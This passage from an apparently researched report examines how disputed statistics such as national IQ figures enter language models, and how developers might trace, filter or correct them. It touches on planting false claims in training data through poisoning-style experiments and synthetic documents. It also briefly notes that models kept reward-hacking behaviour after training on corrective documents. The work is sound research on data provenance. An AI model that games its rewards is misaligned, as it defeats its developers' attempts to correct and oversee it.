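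These percentages are low partly because the sample of 5 million documents contained only 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the pretraining data, so the page with the answer may not have been in it. The larger model was also asked more obscure questions, such as the year Yale's Beinecke Library opened, and the researchers chose questions so that each model answered half of them wrongly. The larger model's lower figure is therefore not evidence that larger models depend less on pages that state a fact.

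### Retraining without the target text

None of these studies checked the rankings by pretraining a model again without the relevant text. Sindlinger and colleagues did so in November 2026, using small GPT-2-style models. They tested facts that link two names, such as Warsaw and Poland, and counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first for all three wordings of the question.

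The researchers trained one model on public-domain and openly licensed text from Common Corpus and another on English Wikipedia. The models recalled only 3.6 and 13.4 percent of the 7,731 facts in the test, respectively. The researchers therefore focused on facts whose two names appeared together at least ten times in the training text. They removed every sentence that mentioned both names, as well as sentences that mentioned only one if that name had fewer than 30,000 mentions, and retrained the models.

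| | Common Corpus | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 5.6 billion | 4.8 billion |
| Facts with at least ten joint mentions | 601 | 3,221 |
| Accuracy on these facts, full text | 18.8% | 20.5% |
| Accuracy after removing the sentences | 15.1% | 17.3% |
| Facts that only the full model had learned | 52 | 261 |
| Best share of top-ten sentences with both names | 35% | 26% |

The removal eliminated surprisingly few of the supported facts, 261 of the about 660 that the Wikipedia model had learned, or roughly 40 percent. The others remained, perhaps because the filter missed some wordings or because a model can guess a country from a name.

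The net drop in accuracy was smaller still, because the retrained models correctly answered some questions that the full models got wrong. Once the text about Warsaw was removed, for example, "Warsaw" no longer competed with "Prague" as the answer to what the capital of the Czech Republic is.

The researchers then tested whether influence functions could find the removed sentences for the 52 and 261 facts that had depended on them. They compared each sentence's influence on the correct answer with its influence on a wrong one. Even with the best method, sentences containing both names made up only about a third of the top ten on Common Corpus and about a quarter on Wikipedia. TrackStar did best on facts, a simplified version of EK-FAC came close, and comparing gradients without a Hessian did worst.

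In the Wikipedia model, 19 percent of the top ten sentences under the EK-FAC variant mentioned both names and 66 percent mentioned only one. Between 4 and 9 percent expressed the right relation with a different answer, and 2 to 13 percent expressed it with neither name. Fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22 percent and overlapped with the other groups. The researchers attribute the fragments to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives too much weight to a single name in a very short text.

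The 35 and 26 percent figures probably understate how well the methods worked. A sentence counted as a success only if it contained both names, but the retraining also left out many sentences with only one, and some of those may have mattered. Comparing right and wrong answers put BM25 at a disadvantage because it cancels out the name they share, leaving the keyword search with only half the fact to look for. This may explain why BM25 scored below the best influence method here, which seems to contradict Chang and colleagues. BM25 did much better when the researchers used the correct statement alone.

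The study used one random seed and models that were tiny by current standards. It is still the best available evidence on how far to trust these rankings for facts. The rankings point towards relevant text on average, but a list of ten sentences for a single fact will contain mostly indirect evidence.

### Searching for exact text

Searching the corpus for the model's own words takes much less computation. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) at the Allen Institute for AI built *OLMoTrace* to do this. It searches the complete training data of the 32-billion-parameter chat version of OLMo 2. That data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

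OLMoTrace relies on infini-gram, a search engine that sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it. Finding a phrase is then like finding a word in a dictionary, and doubling the size of the corpus adds only about one step to the search. OLMoTrace looks for the longest passages in an answer that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the most distinctive ones and shows up to ten documents for each. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes about 4.5 seconds.

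A user who asks about Seattle's Space Needle can click on the claim that it "was built for the 1962 World Fair" and see the web pages that contain those words. For a disputed statistic, the page's address may be the most useful part, because it shows whether the text came from a journal, a ranking site or a critic. But Liu and colleagues warn that a match is not evidence that the document caused the answer. The model might have produced the same words without it.

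Estimates are hard to trace with this kind of search because a bare "62" appears on countless pages, and only the words around it can make a match distinctive. The tool also ends a match at any full stop, which would probably split a decimal such as 45.07. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on the moral judgements of OLMo 2 and found that 86 percent of the matching text was in the model's reasoning and only about 1 percent in the decision itself. An estimate, like a decision, is only a few words long, so it may also account for little of the matching text.

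Small changes in wording can also hide a copy. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted the match, and on passages longer than 15 tokens the tool performed far worse than a method designed for altered code. Changing "average IQ" to "mean national IQ" in a blog post would interrupt a match in the same way.

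For numbers, querying infini-gram directly would be better. A researcher could count how often the corpus contains a country's name followed by the disputed figure, in each likely wording, and then retrieve those pages.

### Tests with planted sources

Other methods compare the model's internal activity instead of its gradients across all weights. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes one called RepT. For each training example, RepT records the model's activations at the end of the question and the direction in which they would have to change for the model to start the answer. It then looks for training examples whose combined record resembles that of the wrong answer.

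The test of RepT used three models fine-tuned on 900 ordinary examples and 100 with a planted error. The errors replaced silver's chemical symbol, Ag, with sodium's, Na, in one version and Canada with Korea in the other. The models repeated the errors in their answers to 78 to 87 percent of test questions. Of RepT's top 100 training examples, 88 to 98 contained the planted error, compared with 28 to 43 for a standard influence function.

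This is an impressive result in an easy setting. The planted examples made up a tenth of the data, and in one version they were all about silver, so a method that simply found every question about silver would have scored well. The researchers did not compare RepT with a keyword search. They also tested only fine-tuning data, so the result doesn't show whether RepT can find a few hundred bad pages among billions.

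The FakeWiki benchmark makes such shortcuts harder to use. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) continued training nine models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, then asked the models short questions about the articles. The collection also contained decoys, which kept an article's topic and most of its wording but removed or altered the facts needed for the answer. On average, the strongest text-search method for each test placed a correct source in its top ten results 37.3 percent of the time. A ranking model trained to reject decoys raised this to 52.2 percent.

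The ranking model found a source 77.2 percent of the time when the questions were plain, but only 17.7 percent of the time when they were indirect. The researchers also counted any paraphrase of an article as a correct source. That is reasonable if the goal is to find the information, but the benchmark therefore doesn't test whether a method can tell an original from its copies. The researchers caution that a high rank doesn't prove that a document caused an answer.

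### A figure copied 500 times

Suppose a corpus contains 625 pages that give a country's score. Five hundred of them repeat a disputed figure of 62, and the remaining 125 split equally among five other figures. A model that matches these frequencies gives 62 a probability of 80 percent.

Removing one copy leaves 499 copies among 624 pages, and the probability falls from 80 to 79.97 percent. The influence formula gives the same result. The 500 copies together are responsible for the whole answer, but each receives the same tiny score, so someone who read the scores one by one might conclude that no page was responsible.

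The 125 pages that give other figures have larger individual scores than the copies. Removing one of them would raise the probability of 62 by 0.128 points, four times the effect of removing a copy, so these pages would come first in a list sorted by size of effect, regardless of direction.

What matters here is group influence, the effect of removing a set of documents together. The standard formula estimates it by adding up the individual scores, which works for small groups but fails badly for large ones:

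| Copies removed | Probability of 62, from summed scores | Probability of 62, after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.97% | 79.97% |
| 50 | 78.4% | 78.3% |
| 250 | 72.0% | 66.7% |
| 450 | 65.6% | 28.6% |
| 500 | 64.0% | 0% |

The sum is wrong because it assumes the curvature of the loss stays the same. As copies disappear, fewer pages constrain the weights, so each further removal moves them more. Recalculating the Hessian for the remaining 125 pages and taking one step from the original weights would give an estimate of 2.6 percent, much closer to zero than 64 percent.

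Software that picks the most likely answer would hide most of this change, because it would keep outputting 62 until only 25 copies were left, when 62 would tie with each of the other figures. An experiment that removed 400 copies and checked only the output would find no effect.

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) studied the same problem in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. They removed groups of 0.25 to 25 percent of the training data from simple statistical models for tasks such as identifying spam and predicting hospital readmissions. The summed scores ranked the groups almost correctly, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but usually underestimated the size of the effect. Koh and colleagues proved that underestimation is expected when the group consists of copies of one example, but they also constructed cases in which the pattern does not hold.

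Their models had a single best setting of the weights, which language models lack. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) adds a correction for large groups, and in one test it helped most when more than a third of the data was removed. That test also used a small, simple model. For a disputed figure, the relevant share is again the group's share of the text on the subject, which is four-fifths in this example.

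Removing a group of documents chosen by influence score can also have less effect than hoped. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers traced toxic output in a 160-million-parameter model. Deleting the most influential 10 percent of documents reduced toxicity by no more than a tenth. Deleting half reduced it by a third but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Targeting particular words within documents worked much better. The source of a disputed figure may likewise be a single row in an otherwise accurate table.

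### A feasible study on an open corpus

A university group using a model with public training data could test whether copies of a disputed table cause the model's estimates. The group would first ask the model offline for every country's figure and keep the countries for which it gives the disputed number. Imputed figures would be especially useful, for the reasons given in the discussion of national IQ.

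Next, the researchers would use infini-gram to find pages with those figures and BM25 to find reworded versions of those pages. People would need to sort the results into copies, criticisms and pages with other figures, since no search method can sort them reliably.

The researchers would then divide the countries at random into two halves. They would train one model on text with the disputed figures for the first half removed, and another on text with the figures for the second half removed. Each country would have one model that had trained on its figure and one that had not. Because a ranking page lists countries from both halves, the researchers would have to delete individual rows instead of whole pages. A third model, trained on the unedited text, would provide a baseline. They would train each version with three random seeds, for nine runs in total, to measure how much the results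 vary by chance.

For each country, the researchers would compare the probability of the disputed figure across the models:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The probability collapses only where the figure is missing | The copies caused the answer |
| The probability is about the same in every model | Other text, a stereotype or copies that the search missed |
| The model without the figure gives a number close to it | The model infers the score from neighbouring countries |

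Testing influence functions would take little extra work. The researchers would sum the influence of each country's copies before retraining, then check whether the countries with the highest sums showed the largest drops. They would need scores computed without scaling the gradients to equal length, since TrackStar's cosines don't add up to a predicted change.

The study would need a manageable amount of computing time with small models. Sindlinger and colleagues estimate that repeating all their reported experiments would take about 730 hours on one modern graphics processor. The greater risk is that a small model would never learn the figures. Their Wikipedia model learned only a fifth of the facts that had at least ten supporting sentences, so the study would have to start with heavily copied figures. Researchers could instead rerun part of a larger model's early training on edited text,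 as Nadkarni and colleagues did with OLMo 2.

Nobody appears to have traced a national IQ answer to training documents, with influence functions or any other method. Shrivastava and Holtzman came closest, but they examined the models' activations, not the training text. They also asked the models for each country's infant mortality, life expectancy and population. Those answers would make good comparisons because many sites copy the official statistics for all three. A method that couldn't trace them would be unlikely to trace a disputed IQ figure. For a commercial model, only the developer could do this tracing.

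## Choosing and filtering the training data

A developer who could trace a wrong figure to its source pages might leave them out of the next training run. Usually, though, developers have to choose the text before they know which pages will cause errors. The table shows what each of their choices would probably do to three pages that print the same disputed country scores:

| Choice | Article in a reputable journal | Site that ranks countries | Article debunking the scores |
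|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl | Stays if a free copy exists | Stays | Stays unless the publisher blocks crawlers |
| List of excluded sites | Stays | Goes only if somebody lists the site | Stays |
| Deduplication | At least one copy stays | Goes if it closely matches an earlier copy | Stays |
| Quality classifier | Stays | Stays if the text is fluent | Stays |
| Keyword filter | Goes | Goes if it uses the keywords | Goes |
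| Claim filter | Probably goes | Probably goes | Goes if the filter misses the criticism |
| Extra weight for reputable sources | Counts for more | Counts for less | Depends on the outlet |
| Source labels | Stays, with a respectable label | Stays, with the site's address | Stays, with the outlet's address |

### Crawls, site lists and duplicates

The choice of crawl determines which dates and publishers the corpus covers. A crawl from before a retraction includes the paper but not the retraction notice, while a recent crawl lacks many publishers that have opted out of crawling. Neither crawl selects for accurate figures.

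A list of excluded sites is easy to apply and explain, but somebody has to compile it. It also removes whole sites, so a developer who excluded a journal over one bad table would lose all its sound papers. It would miss copies of the excluded material on unlisted sites, including most of the state-scripted text that Waight and colleagues found in Chinese web pages.

Deduplication removes repeated text without anyone having to judge its content. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis et al., 2026) describes the method used for a 30-billion-parameter model that the Latvian company Tilde built for 34 European languages. The software marks a paragraph as a duplicate when more than half of its five-word sequences have appeared before, and a document when more than half of its paragraphs are duplicates. Two sites that list the same countries and scores alphabetically would match, but a third that sorts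 them by score would stay because it would share almost no five-word sequences with the others.

Even thorough deduplication may not change the model's answer. In the earlier example, a disputed figure that began with 500 copies stayed the most likely answer until only 25 were left.

### Quality classifiers

Quality classifiers score how closely a page resembles text that developers consider good. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) used FineWeb-Edu, an open corpus that contains only pages that scored at least 3 out of 5 for educational value. A journal article with a table of bad data would probably pass this filter, and a well-written ranking page might too.

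Such filters can even raise the share of harmful text. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a classifier that used Wikipedia as its model of good writing removed 15 percent of all sentences but only 6.5 percent of the harmful ones. The study measured harmful language rather than false claims, but a filter that selects for encyclopedic prose has no obvious way to detect a wrong number either.

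Simpler rules can remove a disputed table by accident. Bergmanis and colleagues dropped documents in which digits made up more than 11 percent of the characters. The line "Nigeria 67" is one-fifth digits, so this rule would remove a bare list of such scores. It would also remove an accurate list of life expectancies, and it would keep the disputed scores if enough text surrounded them.

Quality filtering may also matter less as training runs grow. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared a sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1 percent of the text. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample after enough passes through it. The researchers estimate that unfiltered text would also do best with 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl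 at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times as many as they estimate for the largest training runs so far.

They make an exception for false statements, because they expect a model that often trains on "The capital of France is Copenhagen" to learn the wrong capital, but they argue that such text is rare. For exam questions in four subjects, they had GPT-5 mini classify web documents with matching keywords. On average, between 2.0 and 5.9 documents per question supported the correct answer, and at most 0.23 contradicted it. These results are reassuring for astronomy and world religions. But when a small country's test score is disputed, most of the pages that give any figure may give the disputed one.

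### What TildeOpen removed from its Russian data

TildeOpen is an unusually well-documented case of a developer removing text for political reasons. Bergmanis and colleagues first removed text from listed sites in every language. The lists covered Russian state outlets under EU sanctions and sites that Latvia's media regulator restricts. They also covered the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to get into models' training data than to attract readers.

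The second step applied only to Russian. The researchers still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda and strong anti-Western sentiment in the remaining text. They sorted the documents into 200 clusters with latent Dirichlet allocation, which groups documents by the words that tend to occur together, and dropped every cluster whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues.

This removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents. If those documents were of average length, they contained about 4 billion tokens, more than all the Macedonian text in the corpus before repetition.

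Bergmanis and colleagues regard excluding the sanctioned sites as a legal obligation. They defend the topic filter by saying that Russian law suppresses one side of the debate. People who publicly oppose the war in Ukraine can face up to 15 years in prison, and a law of December 2022 restricts what people can say about LGBT rights. They argue that Russian text on these topics therefore overrepresents the state's view, while text in the other 33 languages comes from places where people can disagree. This argument is less convincing for Turkish, since Turkey also restricts its press heavily.

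The advantage of this rule is that nobody has to judge individual claims. But it would remove both propaganda and a Russian exile's reporting on the war if they fell into the same cluster. It would also miss many disputed numbers. For example, an official inflation figure in a business article would stay, because business was not an excluded topic.

The researchers did not measure the filter's effect. They could not afford to train a second model without it, and they ran no tests for political bias because, they say, suitable tests don't exist for most of the model's languages. They accept that the model may still produce Russian propaganda and that they may have lost some social and cultural detail, for example from forums. The model's good results on grammar and reading comprehension don't show whether the filter worked.

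The researchers could have run a smaller test with questions in one language, without building a new benchmark in 34 languages. They could have trained one copy of a small model on the filtered Russian text and another on the same text plus the dropped 5 percent, then compared their answers to a few dozen questions about the war. Waight and colleagues used a similar design for scripted Chinese news.

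### Removing a whole subject

The best evidence that filtering can keep a model from learning something comes from research on biological weapons. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens and tried to leave out biology that could help someone make a weapon. To measure the effect of the filtering safely, they used questions on related but harmless topics.

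A language model extracted a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The strictest filter removed every document with at least two of the terms, which amounted to 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored about half of them. The classifier used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

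When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance on the weapons-related questions. The researchers found no loss of performance on unrelated subjects. The models also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, whereas a few hundred steps usually undo safeguards added after pretraining.

The filtered models could still answer the questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Filtering therefore affects what a model learns in training but does little to stop it from repeating text it retrieves later. Even if a developer filtered out every page with a disputed score, a chatbot could still fetch one of those pages and repeat the score.

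A single disputed figure is also harder to filter out than a whole subject. Weapons-related biology has a distinctive vocabulary, and a developer may be willing to lose nearly all text about it. But the words around a disputed IQ score also appear in criticism of the score, in better estimates and in textbooks on testing. A filter for "national IQ" and "Lynn" would remove the papers by Wicherts and colleagues along with the tables they criticise.

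Filtering out only the number would remove less text but might leave the misleading story. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on false Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The models still claimed that people had been arrested for arson even when they no longer gave the posts' inflated count. In another test, the count in the training text stayed at 24, and the misleading wording was enough to produce claims of arrests. Similarly, deleting 45.07 from every page about Sierra Leone would leave sentences that call its people unintelligent.

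### Removing single words and numbers

Token-level filtering can remove part of a page and leave the rest. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested it in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* by trying to keep models of up to 1.8 billion parameters from learning medicine. They estimated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as each filtered model did. When they removed whole documents, the largest filtered model matched an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computing. When they hid only the medical tokens, it matched one trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing.

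One version replaced each medical token with a placeholder. The other kept the token visible as context but didn't train the model to predict it. A developer could use the second version on a debunking article, so that the model trains on the critic's argument without learning to produce the disputed number. This might avoid the problem Mayne and colleagues found with warnings written into documents. Nobody appears to have tried it on a disputed statistic, and it would work only if the developer could find the number in each article.

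### A figure on one page in 10,000

Suppose 10,000 pages in a corpus of 100 million repeat a disputed figure as fact. A claim filter removes 90 percent of those pages (its recall) and 1 percent of all other pages (its false-positive rate).

A developer could first search for keywords, then run the claim filter only on the matching pages. Suppose the search finds 99 percent of the pages that repeat the figure and 0.1 percent of the others.

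| | Pages that repeat the figure | Other pages |
|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | 10,000 | 99,990,000 |
| Claim filter alone removes | 9,000 | 999,900 |
| Keyword search and claim filter together remove | 8,910 | About 1,000 |

Used alone, the filter removes 111 other pages for every page it was meant to remove. When it is combined with the keyword search, about 90 percent of the removed pages are the intended ones.

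The second result is too optimistic because it assumes that the filter is just as accurate on the pages that match the keywords. Most of those pages are about the same subject, and some criticize the figure. If the filter mistook a fifth of the matching pages that don't endorse the figure for pages that do, it would wrongly remove about 20,000 pages, more than twice as many as it removed correctly.

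A recall of 90 percent might not change the model's answer anyway. In the hundred-page example from the beginning, 60 pages repeat a score of 62, 25 print it to criticise it, and the other 15 divide equally among 74, 78 and 81. If the model matches frequencies and every mention counts equally, a filter with 90 percent recall would have these effects:

| What the developer removes | Mentions of 62 | All mentions | Probability of 62 |
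|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85 | 100 | 85% |
| 54 of the 60 pages that repeat 62 | 31 | 46 | 67% |
| The same 54 pages and all 25 critical pages | 6 | 21 | 29% |
| The same 54 pages and only the number from the critical pages | 6 | 21 | 29% |

The most likely answer is 62 in every row, because each of the other figures has only five mentions. To change that answer, the filter would have to catch at least 56 of the 60 pages, a recall of about 93 percent, and the developer would also have to deal with the critics' mentions. Rathi and Radford found that even a weak classifier can be effective if the developer makes it flag more text and accepts that it will wrongly remove more. But for a disputed figure, much of the text wrongly removed might be the other evidence on the subject.

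### Weights and source labels

Developers can also keep a page but change how often the model trains on it. For TildeOpen, Bergmanis and colleagues repeated text in the smaller languages up to about two and a half times. This repeats the errors in that text as often as everything else, so a wrong figure's share of the text in its language stays the same. Giving journals more weight would reduce the influence of ranking sites, but it would also increase the influence of any disputed table in a journal.

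Matlin and colleagues suggest using data attribution to find out which properties make documents useful, then testing those properties on new text against methods that need less compute. For country scores, one property to test might be whether a table cites a source. They did not run an experiment to test this approach.

Source labels would let a model learn to associate claims with their sources. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a simple form of labeling, which puts each document's web address at the start of its text for the first 90 percent of training. The last 10 percent omits the addresses so that the model also works without them.

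Most of this research is about faster training. Fan and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with full web addresses did as well after 60 billion tokens as an ordinary one did after 100 billion. Detailed quality scores worked about as well as addresses, although *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) had earlier found a benefit only from addresses. Scores with three levels made no noticeable difference, which raises doubt that a simple "reliable" or "unreliable" label would help much.

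Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, tested a problem closer to that of disputed figures. They trained models on news articles labelled with their web address, country and continent, then asked questions whose answers differ between countries, such as which agency publishes census results. In three-billion-parameter models, labels during training raised the rate at which the model's preferred answer switched correctly between two countries from 21.36 to 24.13 percent. The prompt named the country for both models, so the difference came from training. The gain was small, but larger than in the one-billion-parameter models.

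Labels may help least with questions about statistics, such as a country's average IQ, because people usually ask them in one short sentence. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports experiments with artificial languages in which labels improved results on long prompts but not on short ones.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserts a special marker at random points in unsafe passages. When the model writes an answer, software steers it away from wording that is likely to lead to the marker. A developer could mark pages with disputed statistics in the same way and keep them in the corpus.

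None of these studies tested whether labels make a model less likely to repeat a disputed claim. In a related experiment, *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that 13 models given documents preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible source's information reversed the preference. If training works similarly, a label marking a figure's source as unreliable may not outweigh hundreds of copies of the figure.

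### Keeping some toxic text

Removing bad text can also make a model harder to correct. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus different amounts of text from 4chan, a largely unmoderated forum. They scored the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 100.

| | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan text |
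|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| After training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| With weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The model trained with 4chan text started out more toxic than the one trained without it, but became the less toxic of the two after either correction. Li and colleagues suggest that it had learned a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which made toxicity easier to suppress. Steering, the correction that changes the model's activations while it writes, began to work less well once 4chan text made up more than 10 percent of the training data.

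O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile this with their own success. Toxicity is a tendency that a model can show without precise knowledge, so removing toxic examples doesn't remove the ability. But a technical fact comes from a small set of documents, and a model trained without them can't produce it.

By this reasoning, filtering should work better against an exact figure such as 45.07 than against a general tendency to rate poorer countries as less intelligent. But a model that had learned nothing about the disputed figures could not explain what is wrong with them when a user brought them up, unless it could search for the criticism.

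### Who decides what to remove

Curation is easiest to justify when editors or the people who made up a claim have already settled its status. The hoax papers on bixonimania and papers retracted for fabricated data are good candidates for removal, but the notices and articles that explain the problem should stay. If a developer leaves these papers in, the number of copies on the web determines how much they influence the model, so leaving them in isn't a neutral choice.

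National IQ figures are a harder case, because Warne and other researchers defend them. A developer could keep the papers arguing either side and remove anonymous copies of the tables, which would reduce the advantage that the figures get from repetition. A person or a model would have to recognise the copies that ordinary deduplication misses.

Small languages have less text to spare. TildeOpen's corpus contained 77.5 billion tokens of Russian after filtering but only 0.5 billion of Maltese. Excluding every state-controlled outlet would remove about a tenth of the Uyghur pages in the corpus that Li, Haider and colleagues studied. A developer might decide this is worthwhile, but the model would probably write worse Uyghur, and there may be little independent text on the same events to replace the excluded pages.

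The same methods also let a company impose its own views. In June 2025, Elon Musk wrote on X that his company xAI would use its Grok model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and then retrain on the result. He complained that models train on too much uncorrected garbage. Critics of the national IQ figures could make the same complaint, but they and Musk might disagree about which material is wrong.

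Rewriting is riskier than deletion because it can remove disagreement from the corpus. If Grok changed all 100 pages in the example to give the same score, a model that matches frequencies would always give that score, whether or not it was right. Krestnikov's experiments suggest that pretraining offers little protection against an error this consistent. Hohensinner and colleagues also warn that training on model-written text adds a second layer of unknown sources, because the model that wrote the text was itself trained on undisclosed data.

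### Provenance records and disclosure laws

Outsiders can check a developer's choices only if they know what the developer kept and removed. A provenance record describes where a document came from and how the developer processed it. For a web page, a useful record would include the address, the date of the crawl, the filter scores and any changes to the text. Even this record would not show that a ranking site had copied its table from Lynn unless someone had traced the table back to him.

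Disclosure laws require much less. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template calls for the names of large public datasets and, for pages the companies collected from the web, a list of the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate size, and whether the developer cleaned or modified the data.

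Neither law would normally reveal whether a developer used a particular disputed dataset. A ranking site could appear in the EU list, but the list wouldn't show which of the site's pages the developer used. An entry for a scientific publisher would be even less informative, since it would cover both Lynn's papers and his critics'.

Bergmanis and colleagues refer to the EU rule and go further, naming their source corpora and most of their filtering rules. Several of those corpora are public, including CulturaX and FineWeb 2, so anyone could search them for a disputed table. To find out whether the table passed the filters, they would also need Tilde's own site lists and the final documents.

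A company that wants to keep its corpus secret could still offer a search tool that returns only counts. A researcher could then find out how many training pages mention Sierra Leone and 45.07 together, and how many of them the filters removed.

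## Correcting the model after pretraining

Suppose a developer finds that a trained model gives a country's score as the disputed 62. Removing the pages responsible from the training data would mean retraining the model, so the developer will usually try to correct the existing one. A correction can change how the model answers a direct question about the score, which number it uses to work out other answers, and how it responds to documents that contain the score. It can succeed at one of these and fail at the others.

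### Direct, indirect and retrieval tests

The direct test of a correction is to turn search off and ask the model for the score in many wordings and several languages. If it still answers "62" to one wording in ten, the correction has only partly worked.

The indirect test uses a question whose answer depends on the score but doesn't mention it. Suppose the score uses the IQ scale, with a standard deviation of 15. A researcher could ask how many of 1,000 adults in the country would score above 100. If the average is *m*, the answer is the part of a normal curve that lies more than (100 − *m*) / 15 standard deviations above the mean, so each average leads to a different number:

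| Average the model relies on | Adults per 1,000 who score above 100 |
|---|---|
| 62 | About 6 |
| 74 | About 42 |
| 78 | About 71 |
| 81 | About 103 |

A model that declines to give a country's average score, but answers "about six" to a question whose answer depends on it, is probably still relying on an average of 62. The researcher should ask the same question about a country whose average is undisputed, to check that the model can do the calculation.

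In the retrieval test, the researcher varies only which documents the model receives. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) used a design that would suit a disputed score, with 920 pairs of documents that give conflicting answers to a health question, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight. Each model answered with no document, with the correct one, with the incorrect one, and with both in either order. A test of the country score would pair a document that gives 62 with one that gives a better-supported 78. An extra condition would include several copies of the page with 62.

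### Preference training and written guidance

Preference training, which makes the replies that raters prefer more likely, works most directly on answers to direct questions. In direct preference optimisation, a common version, the loss for one pair of replies is

−log σ(β × [log(P(A) / P₀(A)) − log(P(B) / P₀(B))]).

A is the preferred reply and B is the rejected one. P is the model's current probability of writing a reply, and P₀ is that probability before this training began. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how much a given change in the probabilities counts. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write A relative to B.

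Suppose A is "Published figures run from 62 to 81, and researchers dispute the lowest" and B is "62". Training on many such pairs should change the model's direct answer. But the formula doesn't include the question on 1,000 adults, so the model's answer to that question improves only if the model happens to generalise.

Developers now publish guidance on what the preferred reply should look like. Anthropic released one example, *Claude’s Constitution*, in January 2026. Claude models use the constitution to write training examples and rank possible replies, according to the company's announcement, *Claude’s new constitution*.

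Anthropic wants Claude's confidence to match the evidence, even when that is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". This matters for state statistics, where the official figure may be doubtful. Anthropic also wants Claude to present several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, but under Claude's constitution, "deliberately vague or noncommittal answers" given to avoid controversy are a breach of honesty. Claude could meet that standard on national IQ by giving the main figures and explaining the dispute over the samples, but not by replying only that the subject is sensitive.

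The guidance relies on the model to determine whether a consensus exists, but the model's information about expert opinion comes largely from the same corpus. If 60 pages repeat the figure 62 and 15 pages give other figures, the model may treat 62 as settled and not apply the rule for disputes.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) includes an example in which a user asks for average SAT scores by ethnicity and parental education. In the approved reply, the model looks up the figures, cites the body that runs the test, and adds that factors such as poverty and access to good schools influence the differences. OpenAI labels a refusal "Unwilling to discuss facts".

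This is sensible for the SAT, which large numbers of American students take each year. With national IQ, the main problem is whether the numbers measure what they are supposed to measure, although the question looks similar. A model that copied the pattern of the SAT example could print Lynn's table with a note about poverty, without telling the reader about the 48 children behind the figure for Equatorial Guinea.

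According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 18, 2026 update clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The question "Why is the average IQ in Sierra Leone 45?" has such a premise, and a good reply would question the number before explaining anything.

Models don't always follow a developer's written guidance. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that training can lag behind the Model Spec, can accidentally teach conflicting behaviour and can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the compliance tests OpenAI released in March 2026. OpenAI reports that newer models comply better, although part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules.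 For a disputed statistic, such tests would need indirect questions as well as direct ones.

### Fine-tuning on corrected text

A developer who wants to change the learned number itself can fine-tune the model on documents that state a better one. In the experiments with planted claims, warnings attached to the old figure hardly worked, which suggests that the documents should state the new figure plainly, in many formats, and leave out the old one where possible.

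Slocum and colleagues found that models began to treat a planted claim as true after training on 2,000 to 10,000 synthetic documents. The 2002 national IQ book has figures for 185 countries, so replacing them all at that rate would take 370,000 to 1.85 million documents. At 500 tokens each, that is at most about 0.9 billion tokens, a small fraction of the trillions used in pretraining.

This method has the best evidence for passing the indirect test, since models applied planted claims to tasks that never mentioned them. It also has side effects, such as the reality drift that Nutter and colleagues measured. Later training is another risk, because the documents that Jose and Stastny used changed a model's stated view of reward hacking but did not prevent the usual effects when the model later learned to cheat.

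The bigger difficulty with a contested source is deciding what the documents should state. If a developer trains the model to state that the average IQ in sub-Saharan Africa is 80, the model may present that figure as confidently as it once presented 68. The documents would also need to cover the doubts about what the tests measure there.

### Knowledge editing

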